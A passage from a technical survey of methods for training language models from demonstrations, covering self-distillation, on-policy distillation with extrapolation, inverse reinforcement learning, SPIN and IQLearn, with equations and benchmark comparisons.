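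Self-distillation also beat SFT in an experiment on new facts, but it had more information. The questions were about natural disasters of 2025, which were not in the model's training data. By a strict measure, self-distillation answered 89% correctly and SFT 80%. The self-distillation teacher had both the answer and the source article in its prompt, while SFT trained only on questions and answers. With only the article in the teacher's prompt, self-distillation scored 75%. With only the answer, which gave it the same information as SFT, it scored even lower, so SFT was ahead.

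On the tool-use task, the better teacher and training on the student's own responses both contributed to the gain. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students on a fixed set of the teacher's responses, one by SFT and one by matching the teacher's token probabilities. Both did better than a student trained by SFT on the original demonstrations, but worse than one trained on-policy.

Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. Its results depend on how well the model learns from its prompt. On chemistry, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did four and seven points better. Some students picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." although their prompts contained no text to refer to, because the teacher often started that way. Ignoring the first few tokens during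 training mostly fixed this.

### Feedback on the model's own attempt

The added text can be feedback instead of a demonstration. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) let a model attempt a problem and then add feedback on the attempt to its prompt. The feedback can be an error message or a correct solution from another of the model's attempts. They then recompute the probability of each token in the original attempt with the feedback in the prompt, which needs no further generation.

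In one example, the model had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The log-ratio was near zero for most of the code and clearly negative around the part that set the end of the range, where the mistake was. A pass-or-fail reward would have given every token the same score.

On competition programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation. Self-distillation reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated responses. Training and scoring apparently used the same 131 problems, with half of the tests held back, so these figures are weak evidence of performance on new problems. On science and tool-use questions with a separate test set, self-distillation averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The only feedback on those questions was a correct attempt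 by the model at the same question, when it had produced one.

Part of the gain comes from the content of the feedback, not just from scoring tokens individually. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the log-ratios into one score per response, so that the signal was no more detailed than GRPO's, the method still outperformed GRPO. Different kinds of feedback also complemented each other. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only test output in the prompt, 42.6% with only the model's own correct solutions, and 48.3% with both.

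The student can become more accurate than the initial teacher, because the teacher's weights follow the student's. In the run with both kinds of feedback, the teacher solved 42.5% of the problems before training, and the student solved six percentage points more afterwards. The log-ratio can help even when the teacher almost never solves the problem. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on nine very hard problems, one at a time, using the feedback on its failed attempts. The initial teacher's accuracy was zero on most of these problems. Within 2,750 attempts, the model found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training. Recognising what is wrong with an attempt is apparently easier here than writing a correct one, and the feedback adds information that the model didn't have when it wrote the attempt.

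A teacher with the student's latest weights was unstable in these experiments as well, and reached only 36.1%. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%. The best result, 50.6%, came from a teacher that weighted the frozen model's log-probabilities by 0.99 and the current model's by 0.01. Small models again benefited less, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than it did with GRPO.

### A teacher and a reference

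Self-distillation takes a policy no further than its current teacher. To go past a teacher, a developer can give the reward more weight than the KL term, a method Yang and colleagues call ExOPD. Their objective uses one model, called the *reference*, as both $m^-$ and the anchor. As with $q$ and $p$, β = 1 gives ordinary on-policy distillation, a larger β gives a policy between the reference and the teacher, and a smaller β gives one beyond the teacher.

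Yang and colleagues tested seven weights on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and two teachers, which were copies of that model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming problems with checkable answers. The reference was the original model. For β = 4, 2 and 1.33, accuracy and response length both rose steadily from the original model's level towards the teacher's. This *interpolation* could be useful because it lets a developer trade accuracy for shorter responses.

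At β = 0.8 the students passed their teachers:

- In mathematics, the student averaged 48.0% on four competition benchmarks and the teacher 46.0%.
- In programming, the student averaged 62.1% on three benchmarks and the teacher 61.2%.
- A single student with both teachers averaged 47.7% in mathematics and 62.0% in programming.

To check whether the mathematics teacher just needed more training, Yang and colleagues gave it another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Its score rose to only 46.9%, while the student had needed 50 steps of ExOPD. ExPO needs no training, because it extrapolates the models' weights directly. From the same two teachers, it produced a model that scored 62.6% in programming, slightly more than ExOPD, but only 45.0% in mathematics.

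Only a small amount of extrapolation helped. With the reference as the anchor, β = 0.8 is equivalent to β = 4 with the teacher as the anchor. In the three-response example, this raised the share of C only from 40% to 46%. Some runs were already unstable at β = 0.67.

### Which reference to use

When teacher and student start from the same checkpoint, that checkpoint is the obvious reference. When a small student learns from a large teacher, the reference can be either the student's initial checkpoint or the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. With the student's checkpoint, the log-ratio mixes what the teacher learned during reinforcement learning with every other difference between a large and a small model. The teacher's earlier checkpoint isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, but many developers don't publish it, and running it takes more compute than running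 the small model.

Yang and colleagues had no such checkpoint for their largest teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so they used the student's. ExOPD still helped a 4-billion-parameter student, which averaged 45.3% in mathematics with it, compared with 42.6% for on-policy distillation and 35.1% for SFT on the teacher's responses. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the figures were 25.4%, 23.1% and 13.5%. Both students scored well below the teacher's 59.7%. In a separate test with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, switching to the teacher's earlier checkpoint further improved the 1.7-billion-parameter student in both mathematics and programming.

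The students that surpassed their teachers were the same size as those teachers and started from the same checkpoint. Even under those conditions, students don't reliably surpass their teachers. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* covers four such pairs, from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, and in all four, extrapolating the log-probabilities left the student below its teacher.

One likely reason is noise. ExOPD estimates its update at each position from the single token that the student sampled. Extrapolation adds a term to the variance of this estimate that is proportional to $(1/\beta - 1)^2$, and this term generally doesn't vanish when the student gets close to the teacher. Lowering β from 0.8 to 0.67 makes it four times as large. The paper instead extrapolates the model's *hidden states*, the vectors from which it computes token probabilities. The student learns to match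 vectors slightly beyond the teacher's, so the training signal no longer depends on which token it sampled. With this method, students approached or exceeded their teachers on all four pairs. However, the student and teacher must have matching internals, so the method can't transfer what a large model learned to a small one.

### A small model before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute for large models because every update requires new responses from the model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* proposes running it on a small model and reusing the result to train a stronger student. In this method, Direct-OPD, $m^-$ is the small model before reinforcement learning, $m^+$ is the same model afterwards, and the anchor is the initial version of the student.

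Suppose reinforcement learning raised the probability that the small model checks its work at some point in a solution from 0.1 to 0.2, and the stronger student's probability is 0.3. On-policy distillation towards the small model would lower the student's probability to 0.2. Direct-OPD with β = 1 would raise it to 0.49, because it multiplies the student's odds by 2.25, the factor by which the small model's odds rose.

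In the experiments, reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters from 28.5% to 51.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. A student with 7 billion parameters started at 56.7%. On-policy distillation towards the small model lowered the student's accuracy to about 50%, while Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1%. Direct-OPD raised Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 58.3% and Qwen3-4B, which was already far better than the small model, from 72.5% to 77.6%. All three students also improved on the 2025 competition, by 3 to 8 points. A second pair of small models, from a different training project, raised Qwen3-1.7B to 59.0%.

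The run with Qwen3-1.7B took four hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours, not counting reinforcement learning on the small model. In an experiment that did count it, 1,500 steps took about 5,100 GPU-hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 10,200 for the 7-billion-parameter one. For the same number of steps, reinforcement learning on the small model followed by transfer with Direct-OPD made the 7-billion-parameter model more accurate than direct reinforcement learning did. Transfer roughly halves the GPU-hours needed for one student, and each further student adds very few.

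Reinforcement learning rewarded the small models for solutions whose final answers matched a reference, and the log-ratio carries over what they learned. Yang and colleagues' same-size teachers also learned from checkable answers. No one compared responses by hand, but someone had to supply problems with known answers or tests. These experiments therefore show that a log-ratio can pass on a useful reward from one model to another, but not that the log-ratio between an SFT model and its base contains an equally useful one.

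### Why the KL coefficient has to adapt

Suppose that the small model reached the optimum for some reward $r$ with a KL coefficient of $\beta_T$. Its log-ratio is then $r/\beta_T$ minus a constant for each prompt, and the student's optimal policy is proportional to

$$b(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/(\beta \beta_T)}$$

The effective coefficient is the product of β and $\beta_T$, but $\beta_T$ can't be inferred from the two checkpoints. If the small model had been trained with half the KL coefficient, its log-ratios would be twice as large, and β = 1 would push the student as far as β = 0.5 does with the original pair. In the experiments, the best fixed β varied from pair to pair. Students trained with a small β drifted into generating text that is improbable under both small models, where the log-ratio is large but unreliable, while students trained with a large β hardly learned.

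Direct-OPD therefore adjusts β during training. After each batch, it averages the token rewards over the student's most likely tokens, weighted by the student's probabilities. It raises β by 1% if the average is positive and lowers it by 1% if the average is negative, keeping β between 0.5 and 2.5.

When this average is taken over the full vocabulary, a positive value means that the student is closer to the small model trained with reinforcement learning than to the same model before that training. The rule then increases the penalty for leaving the anchor. It responds to the size of the log-ratios only indirectly, because larger log-ratios move the student faster. It is also slow, since β needs about 160 consecutive steps in one direction to cross its range.

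The average reward settled near zero in the adaptive runs. In a later comparison by Fang and colleagues, an adaptive coefficient starting at 1 gave an average score of 34.1 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.1 and 32.2 for fixed coefficients of 0.1 and 0.01. They didn't test a fixed coefficient near 1, so the adaptive rule may have scored higher only because it kept the coefficient in a sensible range.

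The length of the training responses also affected how reliable the reward was. The researchers usually trained on only the first 2,000 tokens of each response, which still changed the student's token choices throughout responses of about 16,000 tokens. Training on 6,000 tokens changed them even more, but accuracy was 45.6% instead of 48.8%, probably because late in a long response by another model, the small models are scoring text unlike anything they would write themselves.

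### Separating direction from distance

ExOPD and Direct-OPD both rely on a single coefficient to decide how far the target moves, so the distance at each position also depends on the size of the log-ratio there. Where $m^+$ and $m^-$ differ a lot, the target may end up far from the teacher, and where they nearly agree, it hardly moves. D²-OPD, by Fang and colleagues, chooses the direction first and then limits the distance. At each position the target probability of a token $a$ is

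$$\tilde{m}(a) \;\propto\; m^+(a)\, e^{k\, d(a)}$$

Here $d$ is the direction, which gives each token a score. At each position, a quick search finds the strength $k$, the largest value up to 19 that keeps the KL divergence from the target to the teacher at or below $\epsilon$. The target can give probability only to the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. ExOPD with β = 0.8 instead uses a fixed strength of 0.25.

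The usual limit of $\epsilon = 1$ is fairly loose, since the target can still put all its probability on any token that has at least 37% under the teacher. The limit is much stricter for rare tokens. It bounds their total probability under the target, which protects against the rare-response problem. To derive the bound, suppose a group of tokens has probability $\rho$ under the teacher and $w$ under the target. Merging all tokens into two outcomes, inside and outside the group, can't increase the KL divergence, and for two outcomes it is at least $w \log(1/\rho) - \log 2$. Since the divergence can't exceed $\epsilon$, $w$ is at most $(\epsilon + \log 2)/\log(1/\rho)$.

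Wherever the limit takes effect, the unknown scale also stops mattering, because doubling every log-ratio would halve $k$ and leave the target unchanged. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the limit was active at more than 60% of positions early in training and at about a third of them later.

Fang and colleagues combine two log-ratios to get the direction. One compares the teacher with its own earlier checkpoint, and the other compares the teacher with the initial student. The two can have opposite signs. If a token's probability is 0.1 under the student, 0.5 under the earlier checkpoint and 0.3 under the teacher, the first log-ratio is negative and the second is positive. The method takes a weighted average, with more weight on whichever log-ratio varies less across tokens, so that the reference nearer to the teacher has more influence. The student is trained to minimise the KL divergence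 from the target to its own distribution, so that it also learns rare tokens.

Fang and colleagues compared the methods on three pairs of Qwen3 models. In each pair, the student was a base model and the teacher was a larger, post-trained model. Each score is an average over three mathematics benchmarks and comes from a single training run. TOP-D, the strongest competitor for the first pair, distils from a mixture of the teacher and the current student.

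| | 8B to 4B | 4B to 1.7B | 30B to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 19.6 | 4.8 | 27.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 27.6 | 14.2 | 38.9 |
| ExOPD | 32.1 | 20.0 | 33.8 |
| Direct-OPD | 34.1 | 18.3 | 44.5 |
| TOP-D | 37.7 | 19.0 | 43.5 |
| D²-OPD | 47.2 | 22.3 | 46.3 |
| Teacher | 77.8 | 34.7 | 78.4 |

D²-OPD has the best average for every pair, but its lead is large only for the first. For the second pair, SFT followed by on-policy distillation scored 20.8 and beat D²-OPD on two of the three benchmarks. ExOPD did worse than on-policy distillation for the third pair, where no earlier checkpoint of the teacher was available.

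Differences of a point or two in the table don't mean much. ExOPD with β = 1 has the same objective as on-policy distillation, yet for the first pair the two runs scored 26.1 and 27.6.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the KL limit. For the first pair, removing the limit lowered the score from 47.2 to 43.3. Removing the cap on $k$ as well gave 42.7, still better than any competing method. In that run, extrapolation was about as extreme as it can get, because the target put almost all its probability on whichever of the teacher's 16 most likely tokens had the highest direction score. Restricting the target to likely tokens may therefore prevent most of the harm from extrapolation, even without the KL limit.

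For the third pair, loosening the limit raised the score from 43.2 with $\epsilon = 1$ to 46.3 with $\epsilon = 4$, the setting in the table, and to 48.5 with $\epsilon = 16$. A limit of 16 barely constrains the target, which could put all its probability on a token that has a one in nine million chance under the teacher.

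## Learning a reward from demonstrations

A log-ratio reward captures the differences between two existing models. A developer can also train a reward to give high scores to the demonstrations and low scores to the model's own responses, which is how inverse reinforcement learning usually works for language models. The developer then trains the model on this reward. Since this changes the model's responses, the developer may have to update the reward and repeat the process.

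### Alternating between a reward and a policy

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, look for the reward whose optimal policy gives the demonstrations the highest probability:

$$\max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\log \pi_r(y \mid x)\right], \qquad \pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, b(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is a *bilevel* problem, because every candidate reward $r$ comes with its own reinforcement learning problem, whose solution is $\pi_r$. The gradient with respect to the parameters of the reward is simple, however:

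$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\nabla r(x,y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim \pi_r}\left[\nabla r(x,\tilde{y})\right]\Big)$$

The second term comes from $Z(x)$. Each step therefore raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the policy's own responses. The full method alternates between two kinds of training:

1. The current policy writes a response to each demonstrated prompt.
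2. A separate reward model takes many gradient steps on the pairs of demonstrations and responses.
3. The policy trains on the new reward with the usual KL penalty, and the next round begins.

If the reward can be any function, the objective alone doesn't improve on SFT, because a search over rewards is then also a search over policies. An example from Li and colleagues that seems to show otherwise depends on a limit on the reward. There are three possible responses, the anchor is uniform, and the only demonstration is of the third response. SFT moves all the probability to that response. With rewards between 0 and $R$, inverse reinforcement learning gives it only 58% when $R = \beta$, but 99.99% when $R = 10\beta$. Any advantage over SFT has to come from such limits, from the way a separate reward network generalises, or from training that stops before the optimum.

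The method uses a reward model and a policy but trains only one at a time. Li and colleagues estimate that it takes as long as two SFT runs plus generating the responses. To save time, they ran only one round in their experiments with this version, so the reward model was never trained on responses from the improved policy.

The experiments used Pythia models, with 1.4 billion parameters for the policy and 1 billion for the learned reward model. The resulting policy scored higher than SFT on helpfulness and harmlessness. But both the data and the evaluation depended on human preference labels. The demonstrations were responses that people had preferred in Anthropic's HH dataset, narrowed to the 10,000 rated highest by a reward model trained on human preferences. That same preference-trained model then scored the results.

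A version that takes less compute drops the reward model and uses $\beta \log(\pi/b)$ as the reward. With fresh samples from $\pi$, the average update would be the same as in SFT. In practice, the method differs from SFT because it reuses each set of responses for many updates, so they are no longer samples from the current model. It also passes the difference between the two log-ratios through a log-sigmoid, which gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well.

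Li and colleagues applied this version to Zephyr-7b-sft-full, a Mistral 7B model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a large collection of dialogues. The model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks for knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics, rose from 59.5 to 61.0. For Pythia 1.4B, the best average was 37.7, compared with 37.3 after SFT. Li and colleagues proved that the method converges to a stationary point, but did not establish which policy that is.

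### Classifiers that recognise the author

SFT minimises the KL divergence from the expert to the model. This favours *mass-covering* policies, which give some probability to everything the expert might write, even if a limited model must then also cover poor responses in between. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, consider the divergence in the other direction, which is *mode-seeking*: the policy can settle on one kind of good response and ignore the rest. Minimising it means maximising

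$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert. Nobody knows the probability that the expert would have written the model's response, but a classifier can estimate the ratio. Train it to tell demonstrations from the model's responses, and let $c$ be the probability it gives to "demonstration". With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier has $c = \pi_E/(\pi_E + \pi)$, so $\log c - \log(1-c)$ is the log-ratio in the objective and can serve as the reward.

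The standard adversarial method alternates between training the classifier to separate the policy's current responses from the demonstrations and training the policy to produce responses that the classifier scores higher. Sun and van der Schaar instead train one classifier and keep it fixed, because the alternating method takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

A fixed classifier can separate the demonstrations from a small model's text using only features unrelated to quality, such as choice of verbs or formatting. The demonstrations came from GPT-4, whose text differs from a small model's in many such ways. The problem gets worse if the small model has already been through SFT, because its answers are then closer to GPT-4's in quality and the superficial differences matter more.

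Sun and van der Schaar therefore replace the demonstrations with responses from the SFT model, and use responses from the initial model as the negative examples. Both sets then come from closely related models, and what separates them is mostly the effect of fine-tuning. By the same formula as before, the ideal classifier for this pair has a score of

$$\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

if the initial model is the base model. This is the coherent reward, which anyone with both models can compute exactly. A trained classifier could still be more useful than the exact value. It learns from a limited number of samples, so it has to rely on broad regularities and may ignore the small differences between tiny probabilities that inflate the exact log-ratio of rare responses. Their experiments compare several classifiers but don't include the exact log-ratio, so this remains a guess.

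They tested the rewards on prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset, with GPT-2 for harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness. GPT-4 supplied 25,600 demonstrations for harmlessness and 42,700 for helpfulness. The SFT model wrote many responses to each prompt, and they used the reward to pick the best, a procedure called *best-of-N*, without any reinforcement learning. The classifier trained on the initial and SFT models' responses did better than both classifiers that used GPT-4's demonstrations directly. The table shows how this classifier's selections compared with two alternatives, as judged by GPT-4.

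| Opponent | Task | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT output | Harmlessness | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| Ordinary SFT output | Helpfulness | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Best-of-N with a preference-trained reward | Harmlessness | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Best-of-N with a preference-trained reward | Helpfulness | 32% | 30% | 38% |

GPT-4 was both the demonstrator and the judge, so the evaluation may favour a reward that picks GPT-4-like answers. Still, this is the most direct evidence among these studies that an approximation of $\log(q/p)$ can rank responses usefully. It doesn't show that the reward would remain useful during reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to produce responses that are very unlikely under both $p$ and $q$.

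### A value term added to likelihood

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both the separate reward model and the alternation. They rewrite *inverse soft Q-learning*, an existing imitation-learning method known as IQLearn, as SFT with one extra term. For each token $y_t$ of a demonstration, with $s_t$ as the text before it, the loss is

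$$-\log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) + \beta\,\big(v(s_t) + \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \gamma\, v(s_{t+1})\big)^2$$

Here β is the weight of an entropy bonus, which acts as the KL penalty with a uniform anchor. A language model computes a score for every token, called a *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The value $v$ of a state is the log of the sum of those exponentials, so computing it requires no extra network. Plain SFT leaves $v$ undetermined, because adding the same constant to all the logits at one position changes $v$ but none of the probabilities.

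The expression in brackets is, up to scale, the reward that the model implicitly assigns to the token. Since $v(s_t) + \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the token's logit, the reward is that logit minus the discounted value of the next state. If the logit is 3.0, the next state's value is 2.5 and γ is 1, the reward is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25β. The likelihood term pushes the logits of demonstrated tokens up, and the squared term keeps the resulting rewards small. The squared term also links each token to the next state, so information about later tokens affects earlier ones. Such a comparison of successive values is called a *temporal-difference* term. With β = 0, the method is ordinary SFT.

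One loss trains the policy and the reward together on a fixed set of demonstrations, without sampling. An update took 196 milliseconds for the smallest T5 model, compared with 189 for SFT. For the two larger T5 models, updates took 44% and 31% longer than with SFT. An online version mixes in the model's own responses, and generating them took longer than the update.

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model on summarisation, school mathematics and translation. IQLearn generally did slightly better than SFT and produced more varied responses. The clearest gains for T5 were in mathematics. For PaLM 2, the advantage was largest at low sampling temperatures, where the model mostly picks its most likely tokens. Also training on the model's own responses made the output more varied but hardly more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest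 that this is because a language model can only add text and can't take back a mistake, so it has less to gain than a robot from learning how to recover.

GAIL is an adversarial method that trains a classifier and a policy in turns. In experiments with T5, it was stable only when it started from an SFT checkpoint and kept likelihood as part of its loss. In experiments with PaLM 2, it was very hard to stabilise.

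The correlation between the implicit rewards and the quality of complete responses varied widely by task. For the online version, the rank correlation was 0.64 with the overlap between a summary and its reference, 0.43 with a standard translation score, and only 0.17 with whether a mathematical answer was correct. For plain SFT, all three correlations were close to zero. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the low correlation for mathematics to the reward covering every token when only the final number counts. Optimising this reward further could therefore make a policy's solutions look better without getting more answers right.

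### Self-play fine-tuning

SPIN is the simplest of these methods to run. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with an SFT model and treat every demonstration as the winner of a comparison. In round $t$, the current model $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$ to each demonstrated prompt, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

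where $y$ is the demonstration. This is the DPO loss with an automatic label. The trained model then writes the responses for the next round and also replaces $\pi_t$ as the anchor. Chen and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player tries to tell the expert's responses from the model's and the other tries to make them indistinguishable. The first player's score is the log-ratio between the new and old models, so a single update serves both players. SPIN stores one model in training and a frozen copy from the previous round, and has no separate reward model.

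If the model can represent any distribution and each round reaches its optimum, the next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If each round is trained to its optimum, the model matches the expert after one round with β = 1 and covers half the distance on the log scale with β = 2. With β = 0.5 it overshoots by the original distance, and with smaller values it ends each round further from the expert than it started. In practice, training stops well before the optimum, so small values can still work. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger β as the model gets closer to the expert.

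Once the model matches the expert, the demonstration and the model's response come from the same distribution, so any score has the same average on both, and the average margin between them is zero. Because the loss is convex, its average can't be lower than its value at a margin of zero, which is log 2, or about 0.69. The unchanged model already achieves this loss, so no update improves on it. Individual pairs still produce gradients, but these gradients average to zero.

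This argument is about the full distribution of expert responses, but a real dataset usually has only one demonstration per prompt. A large model can learn to recognise those particular texts, and the training loss can then keep falling after the model has learned everything useful, as it can in SFT.

Chen and colleagues ran SPIN on Zephyr-7b-sft-full with 50,000 prompts from its own SFT data. The average on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, with gains of 2.7 points in the first round, 1.3 in the second and less after that. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations from 1 to 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Further passes of SFT over the full dataset added less than a point on the Leaderboard. After two rounds of SPIN, the model also scored higher on the Leaderboard than one trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs with preference labels from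 GPT-4. Li and colleagues later ran two rounds of SPIN on the same checkpoint, but the average rose by only 1.5 points, compared with 4.0 in the original study.

### When the model's own answer is better

One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows why the automatic label often works. Asked how people in Southampton commute, the SFT model made up exact percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. The demonstration explained that it had no current data and said buses had historically been the most popular choice. After one round of SPIN, the model stopped giving percentages.

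But the label doesn't depend on the content of either response. If the demonstration contains an arithmetic error and the model's answer is correct, training makes the error more likely and the correct answer less likely. Such pairs become more common as the model improves. Assuming no two responses are equally good, a model that matches the experts writes the better response in half of all pairs, so half the labels are wrong. If the model is already better than the experts, most labels are wrong and SPIN pulls it back to their level. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations caps performance.

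Models can reach this ceiling with SFT alone. In Sun and van der Schaar's harmlessness task, GPT-2 scored higher after SFT than its demonstrator, GPT-4, according to the reward models used as judges. GPT-4 declined to answer some test prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

The bilevel method and IQLearn also treat the demonstrations as the standard. Zeng, Viano and colleagues justify this by assuming that expert data are of high quality. Comparing the SFT model with the initial model requires a weaker assumption, that fine-tuning improved the model on average. This can be true even if the SFT model writes better answers than some demonstrators.

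### SPIN and inverse reinforcement learning compared

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran the alternating method for more than one round, starting from a Mistral 7B model already trained with SFT on UltraChat. Each round trained a reward model to score the UltraChat demonstrations above the policy's latest responses, then trained the policy on that reward with an online form of DPO. The October 2026 tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues reports the same MT-Bench scores, so the two publications count as one experiment.

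| Model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| SFT | 5.37 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.16 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.29 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one round | 6.33 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, two rounds | 6.60 |

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the SFT model averaged 60.0, SPIN 59.8 after two rounds, and inverse reinforcement learning 62.8. More than half of the gain from inverse reinforcement learning came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly.

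The gain over SFT is fairly convincing for this one model. The comparison with SPIN is much less convincing because SPIN's second round clearly failed, with accuracy on school mathematics dropping from 39.9% to 24.8%. Chen et al. and Li et al. both saw further improvement in the second round with a very similar starting model, so the settings of this run probably caused the failure. After one round, the two methods were only 0.17 points apart on MT-Bench.

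The researchers also tested the rewards on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The SFT model's reward is its log-probability, and SPIN's is the log-ratio between the SPIN model and the SFT model. The last row comes from a separate experiment in the 2026 tutorial, which used a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences from UltraFeedback.

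| Reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT log-probability | 37.3 | 50.1 | 62.2 | 74.1 | 55.9 |
| SPIN, one round | 31.0 | 55.7 | 61.7 | 26.8 | 43.8 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 22.4 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| Learned from demonstrations, two rounds | 79.6 | 62.7 | 48.9 | 87.9 | 69.8 |
| Learned from preference labels | 95.1 | 56.6 | 63.7 | 69.2 | 71.2 |

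On average, a reward learned only from demonstrations came within 1.4 points of one learned from preference labels. The demonstration-based reward was far better at reasoning, worse at ordinary chat, and no better than guessing on safety, where it scored below the SFT log-probability it was meant to improve on. UltraChat may contain too few refusals for the reward to learn when a refusal is the better response.

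SPIN's log-ratio ranked the worse response higher in most chat and reasoning pairs. Length may be one reason. If training lowers the probability of ordinary text in general, each additional token reduces the log-ratio, so longer answers score lower. Neither publication tested the log-ratio between the SFT model and its base, so the result doesn't rule out the coherent reward. It does show that a model can improve on benchmarks even when its log-ratio ranks responses badly, as SPIN's model did after one round.

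In another experiment, Zeng, Liu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter model as demonstrations. The smaller model's win rate against the larger one, as judged by a GPT-4 model, rose from 24% after SFT to 33%. The learned reward also became better at predicting human preferences from round to round. But the larger model had been trained with human preference labels, so the experiment still relied on them indirectly.

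### Choosing between a learned reward and the log-ratio

The log-ratio is cheaper, since both models exist as soon as SFT ends. The alternatives have different requirements:

| Method | Extra training for the reward | Responses needed to train the reward | Can the policy train on prompts without demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of $q$ and $p$ | None | None | Yes |
| Bilevel, separate reward model | A reward model, updated each round | One per demonstration and round | Yes |
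| Classifier for $q$ and $p$ | A reward model, once | Samples from both models | Yes |
| IQLearn, offline | An extra term in SFT | None | No |
| SPIN | None, the policy is the reward | One per demonstration and round | No |

SPIN and offline IQLearn can't use unanswered prompts. A policy with a separate reward model can train on them, but further rounds of reward training still need demonstrations. The classifier for $q$ and $p$ is the exception, because both models can respond to any prompt. A developer could train it on the prompts that the policy will later see.

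The log-ratio also stays the same throughout training, so if the policy finds responses whose reward is too high, nothing corrects the error. The alternating method uses those responses as negative examples in the next round, which lowers their reward. However, the policy then has to learn from a reward that keeps changing, which made GAIL so difficult to train on PaLM 2.

A learned reward can also be wrong in ways that the log-ratio can't, because it can miss differences between $q$ and $p$ that matter. The log-ratio adds up every difference, relevant or not. A separate reward model that ignores only irrelevant differences can generalise better than the policy, which is the advantage that Swamy and colleagues found for reward models trained on preferences. But suppose that every demonstration ends with an offer of further help, and the policy never writes one. A reward that gives 5 points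 for the offer separates all the pairs. With the log-sigmoid loss, the weight of each pair in the gradient then falls from 0.5 to 0.007, so the reward model learns almost nothing else from them. Once the policy has learned to add the offer, a second round of reward training would have to find some other difference. With only one round, the reward for the offer stays in place, and the policy gets little reward for improving anything else.

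## Rewards from a single model's probabilities

A developer can reward responses that are probable under a single model, which avoids the second checkpoint that a log-ratio needs and the separate training that a learned reward needs. The model can be a frozen copy of the policy, the policy itself as it trains, or an unrelated model. These rewards don't subtract the response's log-probability under a base model, so they favour common text as well as good text.

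### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that every model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model. Its output, which they call the *endogenous reward*, is each token's logit minus the value of the next state. This is the same expression as the implicit reward in IQLearn. IQLearn adds a term to SFT to shape this reward, whereas Li and colleagues compute it from a model that has already been trained.

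The derivation resembles the earlier argument that SFT is a search for a reward, but it replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1, which pays the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. Let $s_t$ be the text before token $y_t$. Writing the reward as $r(s_t,y_t) = Q(s_t,y_t) - V(s_{t+1})$, with $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, turns the search for a reward into a search for the $Q$ that maximises

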